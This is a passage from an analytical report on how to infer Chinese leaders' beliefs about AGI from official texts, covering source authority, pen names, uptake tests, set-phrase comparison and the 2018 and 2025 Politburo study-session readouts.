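# Inferring What China's Leaders Believe About Transformative AI from Official Texts: Methods, Errors and Reliability

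## The question and the texts it is put to

Official texts of the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government are the main public evidence of what China's top leaders believe about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The leaders almost never take unscripted questions about it, and records of their discussions are not public. Analysts inside and outside China therefore rely on plans, speeches and the short summaries that state media publish after closed meetings. They disagree mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Some conclude that Beijing is racing to build such systems and others that it has shown little interest in them, often citing the same documents.

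The disagreement bears directly on American policy. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the Commission defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. This argument for a crash programme is much weaker if China is not also trying to build AGI.

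Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argued in a June 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China was not racing to build AGI. According to a summary by the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, he found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI and thought the story of a race served Western companies. He also conceded that he could not see into China's defence sector. In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the argument to a wider audience in The Wire China. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that the top leaders have not made it a national priority or target, and that nobody has seen a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They argued that the race is between American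 companies.

The concession about defence is brief but important. A secret military programme would leave few traces in the civilian plans and advisers' opinions on which this argument relies, so "no signs" is only weak evidence against one. It is stronger evidence against a civilian programme, because the government would have to instruct ministries and provinces in documents that outsiders can usually read.

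Commercial motives have also complicated the dispute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The anecdote is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company describes Chinese intentions, but it does not establish what those intentions are. The article's author has also written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources.

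The question remains open. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, and Kyle Chan, in an analysis of February 2026, came to opposite conclusions about AGI's place in Chinese policy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Errors in either direction matter because Washington may start a race if it wrongly infers that China is racing, or be unprepared for a Chinese programme if it wrongly infers indifference.

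### Belief, desire, orders and effect

An analyst who uses an official text to answer "Is China racing to AGI?" usually answers at least one of four questions, often without noting which: what China's leaders expect to happen, what they would like to happen, what they have ordered officials to do, and what the text is meant to make its readers do.

A remark by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who oversees science and technology, shows how easily these can be confused. Ding said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used the line in an early 2025 debate between two invented characters, a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic takes Ding's words as a statement of what Beijing wants, while the Believer takes them as diplomacy meant to keep American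 policymakers calm. Both readings are possible, but we can't learn from either when Ding expects AGI to arrive, or whether he expects it at all. Nor is the remark an instruction to anyone.

The four do not always go together. A leader can expect AGI and dread it. A leader with no view about AGI can still order enormous spending on chips because American export controls have made foreign supply unreliable. The Skeptic makes nearly this point when he says that narrow economic or military concerns could justify the same spending. And a leader who wants AGI badly may order little if the hardware is out of reach.

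The word "racing" also causes difficulty, because it describes a motive as well as an activity. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others is the primary driver of what it does in frontier AI. On that definition, a country could outspend every rival on AI and still not be racing. Its spending can be roughly observed, but its primary driver has to be inferred, in China's case in large part from official texts.

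This report is about the beliefs of China's leadership, meaning Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee. ChinaTalk's debate ends with the complaint that the usual question "assumes a monolith where none exists", because some founders of Chinese start-ups dream of AGI while policymakers look for practical gains. A ministry, a provincial government, a military newspaper or a company may hold different beliefs from the leadership, so evidence about one of them is evidence about the leadership only if a further argument connects the two.

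### What there is to believe about AGI

Belief in AGI combines several claims. ChinaTalk defines an "AGI-pilled" person as someone who thinks that systems surpassing people in essentially all cognitive domains are possible in principle and likely to emerge within years rather than decades, a belief that justifies large investment. Someone could think such systems are possible without expecting them within years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would be decisive, a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that control, and some other actor is racing or will. They treat the danger of losing control of the system separately. When reading Chinese texts, it is convenient to ask about four things.

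Believing that AGI is possible commits a government to almost nothing. Funding for exploratory research is enough to suggest that its leaders hold this belief.

Official texts can supply harder evidence about how soon leaders expect transformative AI than about whether they think it is possible. Such evidence includes deadlines, or plans for an economy in which machines do most mental work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say China's advisers answer these two questions differently. In their account, most of the influential advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably an insufficient one, which amounts to believing that AGI is possible but not expecting it yet.

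The strong version of the belief that AGI would be decisive is that it would confer what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to permit complete domination of the world. Someone could expect AI to bring vast change and still reject this. Transformer cites an article by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions transformed economies, but no country kept any of them to itself. The comparison is therefore evidence of a belief in transformation, but little evidence either way about a belief in decisive advantage.

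Fears about whether anyone could control AI can be evidence of how powerful a speaker thinks it could become. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that Chinese thought leaders who voice fears of existential risk must believe in truly transformative AI, since otherwise they would have nothing to fear. The inference is sound if it means only that they think such AI is possible. It doesn't show when they expect it, because people prepare for distant events as well as near ones. It also works only where the speaker means existential risk, and an official who warns of "risks" from AI may be thinking of fraud or unemployment.

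Different answers lead to different policies, as a numerical example that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the racing view (which they reject) shows. Suppose two states each receive 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and receive 2, although each would have received 3 if both had held back.

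If the leaders of both states instead think that a lone winner would quite likely lose control of what it had built, racing alone is worth 1 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who holds back, because it is worth 3 rather than 1, but racing is still the best reply to a rival who races. The outcome now depends on what each government thinks the other is doing, so a government that misreads its rival's documents can bring about the worse result, in which both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a state's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

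### The Party, the state and the Politburo

China has two parallel hierarchies, the Chinese Communist Party and the state. The Party sets the direction and the state carries it out. The Party has committees inside ministries, universities and most large companies to see that its direction is followed. The State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, directs the ministries and issues national plans. The legislature, the National People's Congress, approves the Five-Year Plans.

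On the Party side, a Central Committee of about two hundred full members meets roughly once a year. The Politburo acts for it between meetings. The Politburo had 24 members when the Party chose it in October 2022, and its seven most senior members form the Standing Committee. Xi Jinping leads the Party as General Secretary and the state as President. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the armed forces. This chain of command does not run through the State Council, which is one reason civilian AI plans reveal so little about the military.

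At regular meetings, held about once a month, Politburo members review the economy, approve documents and settle personnel and disciplinary matters. Afterwards the state news agency Xinhua usually issues a readout, the official summary of a closed meeting. It is written in a collective voice, with formulas such as "the meeting pointed out", and includes no votes, dissent or account of who argued for what.

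A study session (集体学习, literally "collective study") is a different kind of event, though the two often fall on the same day and newspapers sometimes confuse them. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, writing shortly after the April 2025 session on AI, describes these sessions as two-hour gatherings of the top leadership on a topic the General Secretary considers a priority. Hu Jintao established the format soon after he took over the Party in 2002. Most of the session is a lecture, usually by an academic and occasionally by a Politburo member, though under Xi more of the speakers have come from within the party-state. Xi closes with his own remarks.

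Xi's remarks are nearly all that the public gets. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua readout from the first session on AI includes one sentence about Gao Wen, a Peking University professor, who explained the issue and offered suggestions. Another sentence records that the members listened carefully and discussed it. Almost everything else paraphrases Xi. The readout gives no details of what Gao told the Politburo about the future of AI.

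The lectures take a long time to prepare. According to the ChinaTalk contributor, Party functionaries choose the expert and work through the lecture with him until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he had needed more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. On that schedule, work on the April 2025 session would have begun around January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with its R1 model. The contributor presents R1 as the obvious explanation for the session's timing, which is plausible but depends on a guess about when preparation began.

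Officials vet and rehearse the lectures for months, which makes a study session a poor setting for changing the leader's mind. The contributor concludes that the sessions typically "solidify and broadcast" views and seldom introduce new policy. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes from 2007, said they are used to send signals to lower officials, help carry out policy, polish the leaders' image and forge consensus among the central leadership. If the leadership still has to forge a consensus, some members may arrive unpersuaded, and the readout shows Xi's position but not how many of his colleagues already shared it.

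Sessions can still precede action. One on military governance in July 2023 came a few months before the removal of nine generals, and in 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. So sessions usually, but not always, reflect "settled views". The evidence for this claim is thinner than its frequent repetition suggests. The detail about months of preparation comes from one lecturer, who spoke on a subject where doctrine had been fixed for decades. A lecturer on a fast-moving technology may have more freedom.

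### The central texts

Most of the argument over what the leadership believes relies on seven texts. Outsiders have only readouts of the two study sessions and the 2023 Politburo meeting. The government published the two State Council documents and the Five-Year Plan in full.

- July 2017: the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.
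- 31 October 2018: the Politburo's first study session on AI, with Gao Wen as lecturer.
- April 2023: a regular Politburo meeting whose readout called for the development of 通用人工智能, "general AI", a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.
- 25 April 2025: the second study session on AI, with Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University as lecturer.
- August 2025: the State Council's Opinions on AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.
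- March 2026: the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, with a line that Transformer renders as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- July 2026: Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai.

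## Establishing who speaks in a text and with what authority

The seven central texts come from the top of the Party or the state. Much of the other evidence about AGI comes from lower down, for example from an essay in a military newspaper, a professor's proposal or a city's subsidy scheme. Before reading such a text for its content, an analyst should find out who issued it, who wrote it, what kind of text it is, who it was written for and where it appeared.

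After Donald Trump, then president-elect, spoke by phone with Taiwan's president in 2016, the Guardian ran a headline saying that Chinese "state media" had called for a plan to take the island by force. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) traces the headline to an editorial in the Global Times. "State media" was accurate but misleading, because the Global Times is a mass-market tabloid that has to sell copies. It belongs to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, but doesn't speak for it. An editorial has only as much authority as the paper that prints it, so this one was weak evidence of the government's plans.

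### A ranking of sources

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, ranks a comment's authority by its issuer's standing in the institutional hierarchy. A People's Daily editorial represents the newspaper and therefore the Central Committee, which sponsors the paper. Xinhua belongs to the State Council, but commentary by its own writers ranks low because it does not represent the agency as an institution. Michael Swaine's *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012) divides sources into three classes. Official statements and the leading newspapers' editorials are authoritative, articles under certain institutional pen names are quasi-authoritative, and other signed articles are non-authoritative wherever they appear.

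Extended to texts about AI, the rule gives roughly this order, with the most authoritative first.

| Kind of text | Whose position it expresses | What it can show about the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's published speeches and articles; Central Committee decisions; Politburo readouts | Xi and the leadership | The line they have approved for publication, but not their private expectations |
| State Council plans and opinions | The cabinet, working within the Party's line | Goals and orders that the leadership supports or at least accepts |
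| Ministry notices and ministers' speeches | One ministry, or one minister | How officials near the top understand their instructions |
| Editorials and commentator articles in People's Daily and Qiushi, the Central Committee's journal | The publication, and through it the Central Committee | The current line and the reasons the Party gives for it |
| Articles under house pen names | The department or newspaper desk behind the name | What one part of the Party wants to promote |
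| Signed articles by experts | The author | Which opinions editors regard as permissible |
| Local measures | A province, city or district | How local officials interpret the centre's wishes |
| Proposals by delegates to the annual political meetings | The delegate, and often an employer | What people with some access want from the state |
| Think-tank papers | The authors | Arguments that might reach the leadership |

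The ranking is not strict, because it combines the power to give orders with the authority to state the Party's line. A ministry notice binds officials, but a People's Daily editorial, which does not, is probably better evidence of the line. Texts in the same publication can also differ in authority. A speech by Xi in Qiushi has Xi's authority, while a professor's signed article in the same issue has only the professor's.

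The most authoritative texts are often vague. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* gives the example of the Party's goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, which could mean a military with the best equipment, one able to defeat the United States in a regional war or one that can operate globally. The leaders may not have decided which. Analysts turn to lower-ranking texts for detail, but those texts carry less authority. In the summer of 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to an introduction to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. The remark comes close to stating a belief in transformative AI, but Wu made it in a keynote at an AI conference, where such remarks are common, and a speech of this kind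 does not commit the State Council or even his own ministry.

Scholars disagree most about pen names. Teams in Party departments and at newspaper desks publish under names that look like a person's but sound like abbreviations of the team's role. "Ren Zhongping", for example, sounds like a contraction of "important People's Daily commentary". Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, collected the names of more than 20 such teams, and some of the low-level officials they interviewed knew which unit used which name. People's Daily uses "Ke Jiaoping" for commentary on science and education, which would be a natural place to look for views on AI. The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (2017) attributes "Guo Ping" to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

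Swaine at first classed "Zhong Sheng", a pen name People's Daily uses for commentary on foreign affairs, as quasi-authoritative. In later work, as The China Project notes, he demoted it to a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* gives pen names more weight, arguing that those it investigates represent the views of the organs above them, though with less authority than People's Daily's premium commentary. On either account, a pen-name article reflects the views of the unit behind it more directly than those of the leadership. Such classifications can also go out of date. Miller notes in *Valedictory* (2018) that People's Daily has published almost no "editorial department articles", once its most authoritative form, since 1977.

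Good evidence suggests that the Chinese government, as well as foreign scholars, treats these ranks as meaningful. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) describes how Beijing, before using force, often tried to deter an opponent by moving through a graded series of protests, press commentary and leaders' statements. This would be pointless if foreign governments could not tell one grade from another. But the evidence comes from military crises, and the ranking is less well tested for AI policy, which has no comparable record of signals followed by action.

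An analyst's conclusion can depend on the rank of the sources they read. Swaine compared Chinese reactions to the Obama administration's "pivot" to Asia and found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative comments, against about a hundred non-authoritative ones. The authoritative comments were restrained, while the non-authoritative ones were much more critical and often alarmist. An analyst who sampled Chinese media at random would have concluded that the reaction was alarmist.

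But Swaine thought it likely that the leaders shared many of the lower-ranking writers' suspicions and kept quiet for reasons of policy, among them a change of leadership that autumn and a wish not to frighten China's neighbours. Rank measures how far a text commits the leadership, not how closely it matches what the leaders privately think. A low-ranking text may match their beliefs quite well, but the analyst needs a reason other than rank to think so.

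### The PLA Daily article

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* appeared in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, on 21 January 2025, and at first looks like evidence from a high-ranking source. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, are at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. The university trains the most senior commanders and reports directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order that gave him a merit citation.

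Rong and Hu expect AGI to cause enormous disruption by speeding up science and technology, and reject the idea that it would merely improve existing weapons. They want the armed forces to give it priority. They also discuss losing control of it, citing the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They add that some researchers doubt whether people could supervise a superintelligent system, and ask whether anyone could truly control a powerful AGI. Rong and Hu conclude that China should embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and learn to guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack.

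The article's placement considerably reduces its authority. It appeared on page 7, in the Military Forum section, as part of a column on "intelligentized" warfare that had run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023. A signed article expresses its authors' opinions, whereas an editorial in PLA Daily would express the position of the military's political department and so of the armed forces. This one reads like a contribution to a debate, since most of its headings are questions, such as "Will AGI make war disappear?" In an afterword less enthusiastic than the article, the editor warns that people who think they have completed 90 per cent of the journey to stronger AI keep finding that they have barely passed 10 per cent.

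The authors may not have had a clear idea of AGI. They use the English acronym throughout, which the translator takes as a sign that they mean human-level AI and not general-purpose AI. Yet they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", which implies that AGI already exists. They seem to have taken some of their material from the press, since they repeat a common error in news coverage by crediting a well-known wargaming study to Cornell University. Its authors worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech and elsewhere. Hu, a designer of computer wargames, may also have had a professional interest in stressing AI's importance. The Asan Forum describes how China's army, navy and air force similarly emphasise missions that justify larger budgets.

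The article is still useful evidence about the military. It shows that in January 2025 two well-placed teachers of senior officers took AGI seriously, and that editors who review articles for political conformity considered loss of control a suitable subject for soldiers to read about. The translator goes further, saying that it seems wrong to assume that strategic thinking about AGI is absent from "the uppermost echelons in China". That assumption may well be wrong, but the article does little to show it, because a long-running discussion column could easily have published an essay like this whether Xi expected AGI within five years or had never thought about it. Xi's signature on a merit citation shows that he honoured Hu's career, not that he has read Hu on AGI or agrees with him.

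Later military writing gives little reason to raise the estimate. According to the translator, it turned in 2025 and 2026 to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek's models, procurement and connecting AI to command systems, with no visible follow-up to the discussion of AGI. The translator doesn't describe a systematic search, so a later article could overturn this. The practical focus fits the military's established programme of "intelligentization", the use of AI-based weapons systems, which requires no belief in AGI. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) describes intelligentization as the focus of recent reforms.

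### Zhu Songchun's proposal

One of the most quotable Chinese statements about racing to AGI comes from a professor, Zhu Songchun. In March 2023 he submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each spring alongside the legislature. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, Zhu called AGI the equivalent of the "atomic bomb" in information technology. He urged China to raise it to the level of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. He wanted national planning of research, industry and investment funds for an AGI under domestic control.

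If a briefing attributed this proposal to "a senior Chinese adviser", it would look like proof of a crash programme. But Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which would be an obvious candidate for the money. He made the usual argument for a grant, saying that Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI, that the gap with the United States might widen, and that the state should take notice.

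The proposal is evidence against a large national programme at the time. Zhu was well placed to hear of one, at least on the civilian side, and would have had little reason to ask for what the state was already doing. This also makes it somewhat less likely that the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" Altman reportedly described in 2017 existed.

Other delegates' requests that spring also tended to match their occupations. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, wanted a public computing platform and more support for domestic AI software and hardware. Qi Xiangdong, the president of a cybersecurity firm, warned that ChatGPT would turn ordinary people into hackers and recommended developing security models. They may all have been sincere, since people often choose a field because they think it is important. But delegates had a reason to exaggerate even if they believed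 what they said, and receiving their proposals did not commit the leadership to anything.

Zhu's remark about his colleagues is more informative. He said that six months earlier many experts in China had considered AGI unreachable, and that ChatGPT had since made it seem within reach to the public. This remark also served his interests, because it helped him present the request as timely. But his listeners could easily have contradicted him, and the remark suggests that belief in AGI was still new or contested among the experts whom officials would have consulted.

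### Local measures for general AI

Local governments can act as well as make requests. In the weeks after the Politburo called for the development of general AI in April 2023, the Beijing city government issued measures to promote it and a partnership plan for the industry. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* describes a plan to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a local supercomputing centre, with extra capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A data partnership would begin with nine members. The city called its need for computing power "urgent".

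Heide treats the documents as implementing a national change of policy, and the dates support him, since the capital's officials issued them within a few weeks of the Politburo's statement. But that is a short time to prepare two detailed documents, so work on them may have begun earlier. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* reports that Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021, and that in 2022 a district of Hangzhou promoted a start-up founder who dreamed of changing the world with AGI. Whatever these local officials meant by the term, they were using it before the Politburo did, so obedience to the Politburo cannot fully explain the documents.

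Competition for money and companies explains much of the rest. Beijing is home to many of China's most advanced AI firms and institutes, so cheaper computing power there helps its own economy. Anhui, the home province of iFlytek, issued its own policies on general AI later in 2023. A local government with an AI industry to support would want measures like these even if its officials thought AGI was a fantasy. A term the Politburo had just endorsed was a good label for such measures.

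Beijing's measures support research on agentic behaviour, on alternative routes to general systems and on "intent alignment", which means making an AI system do what people intend. The Politburo had asked for attention to risk, so obedience could explain a section on safety, but it hardly explains the specialist vocabulary. Someone involved in the drafting evidently knew the technical debate and perhaps took AGI seriously. That person could have been an adviser from one of the city's institutes, whose beliefs would tell us little about the mayor's and even less about Xi's.

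If the central leadership changed its wording, officials' responses would help to separate these motives. Officials who had merely obeyed would adopt the new slogan. Those who wanted money would adopt it too, and probably use it to fund the same companies. Those who believed in the research would have a reason to keep funding long-term work on general systems after it stopped earning them credit with their superiors. About the leadership, the 2023 documents show only that Beijing's city officials thought the Politburo meant its sentence seriously enough to be worth acting on.

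### The test of uptake

A low-ranking text becomes much better evidence if a higher body later repeats its wording. Miller asks whether specialists' articles have any political importance before a leader takes them up. Chinese experts advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, she writes, and most pitches presumably fail. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) applied a similar test to threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, then editor of the Global Times. Other government and media outlets had not amplified the threats, which supported RAND's judgement that they were "entrepreneurial messaging" by Hu and not a signal from the government.

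In a crisis, it is difficult to wait and see whether anyone senior repeats a phrase. In July 2022 Hu, who had by then retired as editor, tweeted that China's military would be justified in using force to stop Nancy Pelosi's plane from landing in Taipei. The Diplomat's *China US Policy Signaling and Perceptions* (2025) reports that Chinese as well as American interviewees disagreed over whether the tweet was authoritative. The Pentagon took it seriously. An analyst studying beliefs about AGI can usually wait months.

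A shared phrase is good evidence that one speaker influenced another only if the phrase is distinctive. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told the March 2023 meetings that large models would usher in a new industrial revolution, and Wu, the vice minister, used the same expression a few months later. This doesn't show that Wu got it from Zhou, because people routinely compare new technologies with the Industrial Revolution. Zhu's comparison of AGI to "two bombs, one satellite" is much more distinctive, but the Politburo's sentence, which came about eight weeks after his proposal, mentions general AI without including the comparison or his request for a national programme. At most, the leadership had taken up his topic, which was by then widely discussed because of ChatGPT.

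The analyst must also check whether wording moved up or down the hierarchy. Beijing's measures repeated the Politburo's term, so the wording moved down, which is evidence of how officials respond to the leadership, not of what persuaded it. If "intent alignment" later appeared in a State Council plan, the wording may have moved up. Reposting an article doesn't count as upward movement. Xinhua and the newspaper Guangming Daily both carried the PLA Daily article online, but it remained a signed article by Rong and Hu, and neither outlet adopted its argument.

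A text that fails the test may still reflect what leaders believe, because they can accept an idea but drop its wording, or act on it in secret. Here too, the absence of later official texts is stronger evidence in civilian policy than in military matters. If Zhu's proposal had succeeded, some trace of it should appear in a State Council document, but the lack of a follow-up to the PLA Daily article is only weak evidence that senior commanders lost interest.

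## Comparing set phrases with earlier texts

Even when a text does express the leadership's position, an analyst has to work out which of its words are informative, because the drafters of Politburo readouts and national plans reuse wording from earlier ones. A sentence that looks alarming or ambitious by itself may have appeared in every official text on the subject for years, and the analyst can only find out by reading those texts.

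### What set phrases do

A set phrase (提法, tifa) is wording that the Party's leaders have approved and officials repeat verbatim. Li Chi, who began the English-language study of these phrases in the 1950s, thought they stood out from ordinary prose "like the hard and dark knots of the bark of a tree" (quoted in Wang, 2025, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*).

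The phrases help the leaders direct a very large bureaucracy. Wang describes how the leaders settle disagreements in private, then announce the result through the Party's media in a fixed phrase that lower-level Party committees have to study. Choosing the phrase can take a long time. In 1986 a group planning political reforms argued for two days over how to summarise its decision before settling on "building a socialist democracy", which went into the next Party Congress report.

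Officials also repeat phrases to show loyalty (表态, biaotai), so thirty provincial leaders can repeat Xi's words about AI without revealing what they think about it. Wang finds the exceptions more revealing. When an official responds to a new phrase with a different one, or gives it his own meaning, the leaders may still be arguing.

A change in a set phrase can signal a change in policy. Before 2013 the Party said that markets had a "fundamental role" in allocating resources, and after that year's reforms it called this a "decisive role". The rest of the sentence hardly changed, so a reader who did not know the earlier version would have had no reason to notice the new adjective.

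In the standard study of this formalised language, *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), Michael Schoenhals calls it "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state" and describes the frequent circulars that tell officials which terms are correct. Those officials had a saying that a formulation one millimetre off the mark would put the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. In another passage, quoted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*, Schoenhals observes that the leadership approves a formulation because it judges it "politically useful and clever". A new phrase can therefore directly show, at most, that the leaders wanted officials to start using it. They may have wanted this because their beliefs had changed, but there are other possible reasons.

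China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's public language, has often objected to careless readings of it. Wang cites a complaint by two of its writers, David Bandurski and Chu Yang, that many foreign readers treat the Party's words "as though leaders are simply saying things". The group's sister site, Lingua Sinica, does count words, but in People's Daily over long periods. The newspaper suits this method because its language is repetitive and its page count and density of text have been fairly constant over its history. In 2025, others claimed to see a shift in Xi's standing. The site argued in July that it was too early to tell, and the full-year figures showed no change in how far Xi dominated the newspaper. Half a year of coverage was too little to support a claim about Xi's own position, yet claims about AI often rest on a single document. Wang warns specifically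 against drawing political conclusions from how often a word occurs in one speech.

### Making the comparison

The analyst first searches for the phrase's earliest use, because a phrase is new only if no earlier text contains it. The analyst then builds a baseline from earlier texts of the same genre, comparing a readout with earlier readouts, a Five-Year Plan with earlier Plans, or a speech to foreigners with earlier speeches to foreigners. This holds audience and purpose roughly constant, which is necessary because they affect wording at least as much as belief does.

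The next step is to mark what the drafters have added, dropped, or moved to a more or less prominent place, and where they have chosen a stronger or weaker verb. Interpretation should wait until this is done, because someone who already thinks that Beijing is racing to AGI, or that it is indifferent, can find support in almost any paragraph of a Chinese plan.

Comparison with earlier texts is useful because it identifies phrases the drafters would have included whatever the leaders believed. The presence of such a phrase is no evidence about the leaders' beliefs. The method is weaker when a phrase stays the same but its meaning changes. Wang recalls a complaint in a 1975 CIA assessment that certain catchphrases "mean different things at different times".

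### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

The readouts of the Politburo's two study sessions on AI are well suited to comparison because they follow the same format. The table sets DigiChina's translation of the first readout beside the translation of the second in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025).

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
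| Topic of the session | The current state and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| What AI is | A "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect | A "strategic technology" |
| Research | Breakthroughs in "theories, methods, tools and systems"; scientists to enter a "no man's land" | Breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools" |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | The same aim, now naming high-end chips and basic software |
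| Application | Long passages on industry, public services and government | A shorter passage on industry, but a place in the headline |
| Risk | "Potential risks", to analyse and prevent | "Unprecedented risks and challenges", with monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| Laws and ethics | "Establish and improve" them | "Hasten" to formulate and improve them |
| The standard for AI | "Secure, reliable, and controllable" | Safe, reliable and controllable |
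| Other countries | No mention of cooperation | A closing paragraph on cooperation and the Global South |

The standard for AI did not change. Both readouts use the same three Chinese words, 安全、可靠、可控, and the change from "secure" to "safe" in the English is a difference between translators. A reader comparing only the English could have mistaken it for a change in the standard.

English versions can also omit whole sentences. In 2025 Xi praised the country's progress and then admitted to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. The admission is in the Chinese text, for example in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, but missing from the version posted as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi had also spoken of shortcomings in 2018, so anyone comparing the 2018 readout with CSET's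 version would have wrongly recorded that he had dropped the admission, and might have concluded that the leadership had grown more confident.

Application did become more prominent, since it moved into the headline. Kristy Loke, who commented on the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, took the emphasis as a sign that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without a race to AGI. The 2018 readout fits her view of China's preferences, because it discusses application at even greater length, from factories to elder care, and she notes that the emphasis matches principles Xi set out in 2020. But this continuity also limits what we can infer from the 2025 text about the leaders' views on AGI. Xi was already stressing application four years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field were discussing AGI, so the emphasis can't be a response to that discussion.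 It would probably have appeared in 2025 whether or not the leaders had considered AGI and decided against it.

The same check also works against readings on the other side. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society summed up the 2025 session as "game on for AI supremacy", with some grounds, since Xi spoke of taking the lead and gaining an advantage. But in 2018 Xi had already called for China to gain the initiative in global competition, march in the front ranks of AI theory and occupy the high ground in core technologies. If anything, his earlier language about frontier research was bolder. The drafters' addition in 2025 was the mention of chips and basic software, which more than two years of American export controls are enough to explain.

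Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, noted another addition, Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research. AI researchers abroad use the expression for leaps in capability, and she suggested that policymakers tacitly support AGI so long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. But the earlier uses she found vary widely. A People's Daily article from March 2025 used the phrase in one place for redefining the boundaries of human wisdom and in another for upgrading traditional industries, and others had applied it to administrative law. Officials use it too loosely for it to identify a belief about AGI, and in the readout it refers only to how scientists do research.

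### Whether "unprecedented" marked a shift

Analysts disagreed mainly about the 2025 readout's paragraph on risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He wrote of an "apparent shift", expected regulation to follow soon, and thought that people in China who worry about AI safety were gaining influence, though they were still a minority. Helen Toner of CSET was instead struck by how closely the readout matched the Party's past messaging, given how much the technology had changed.

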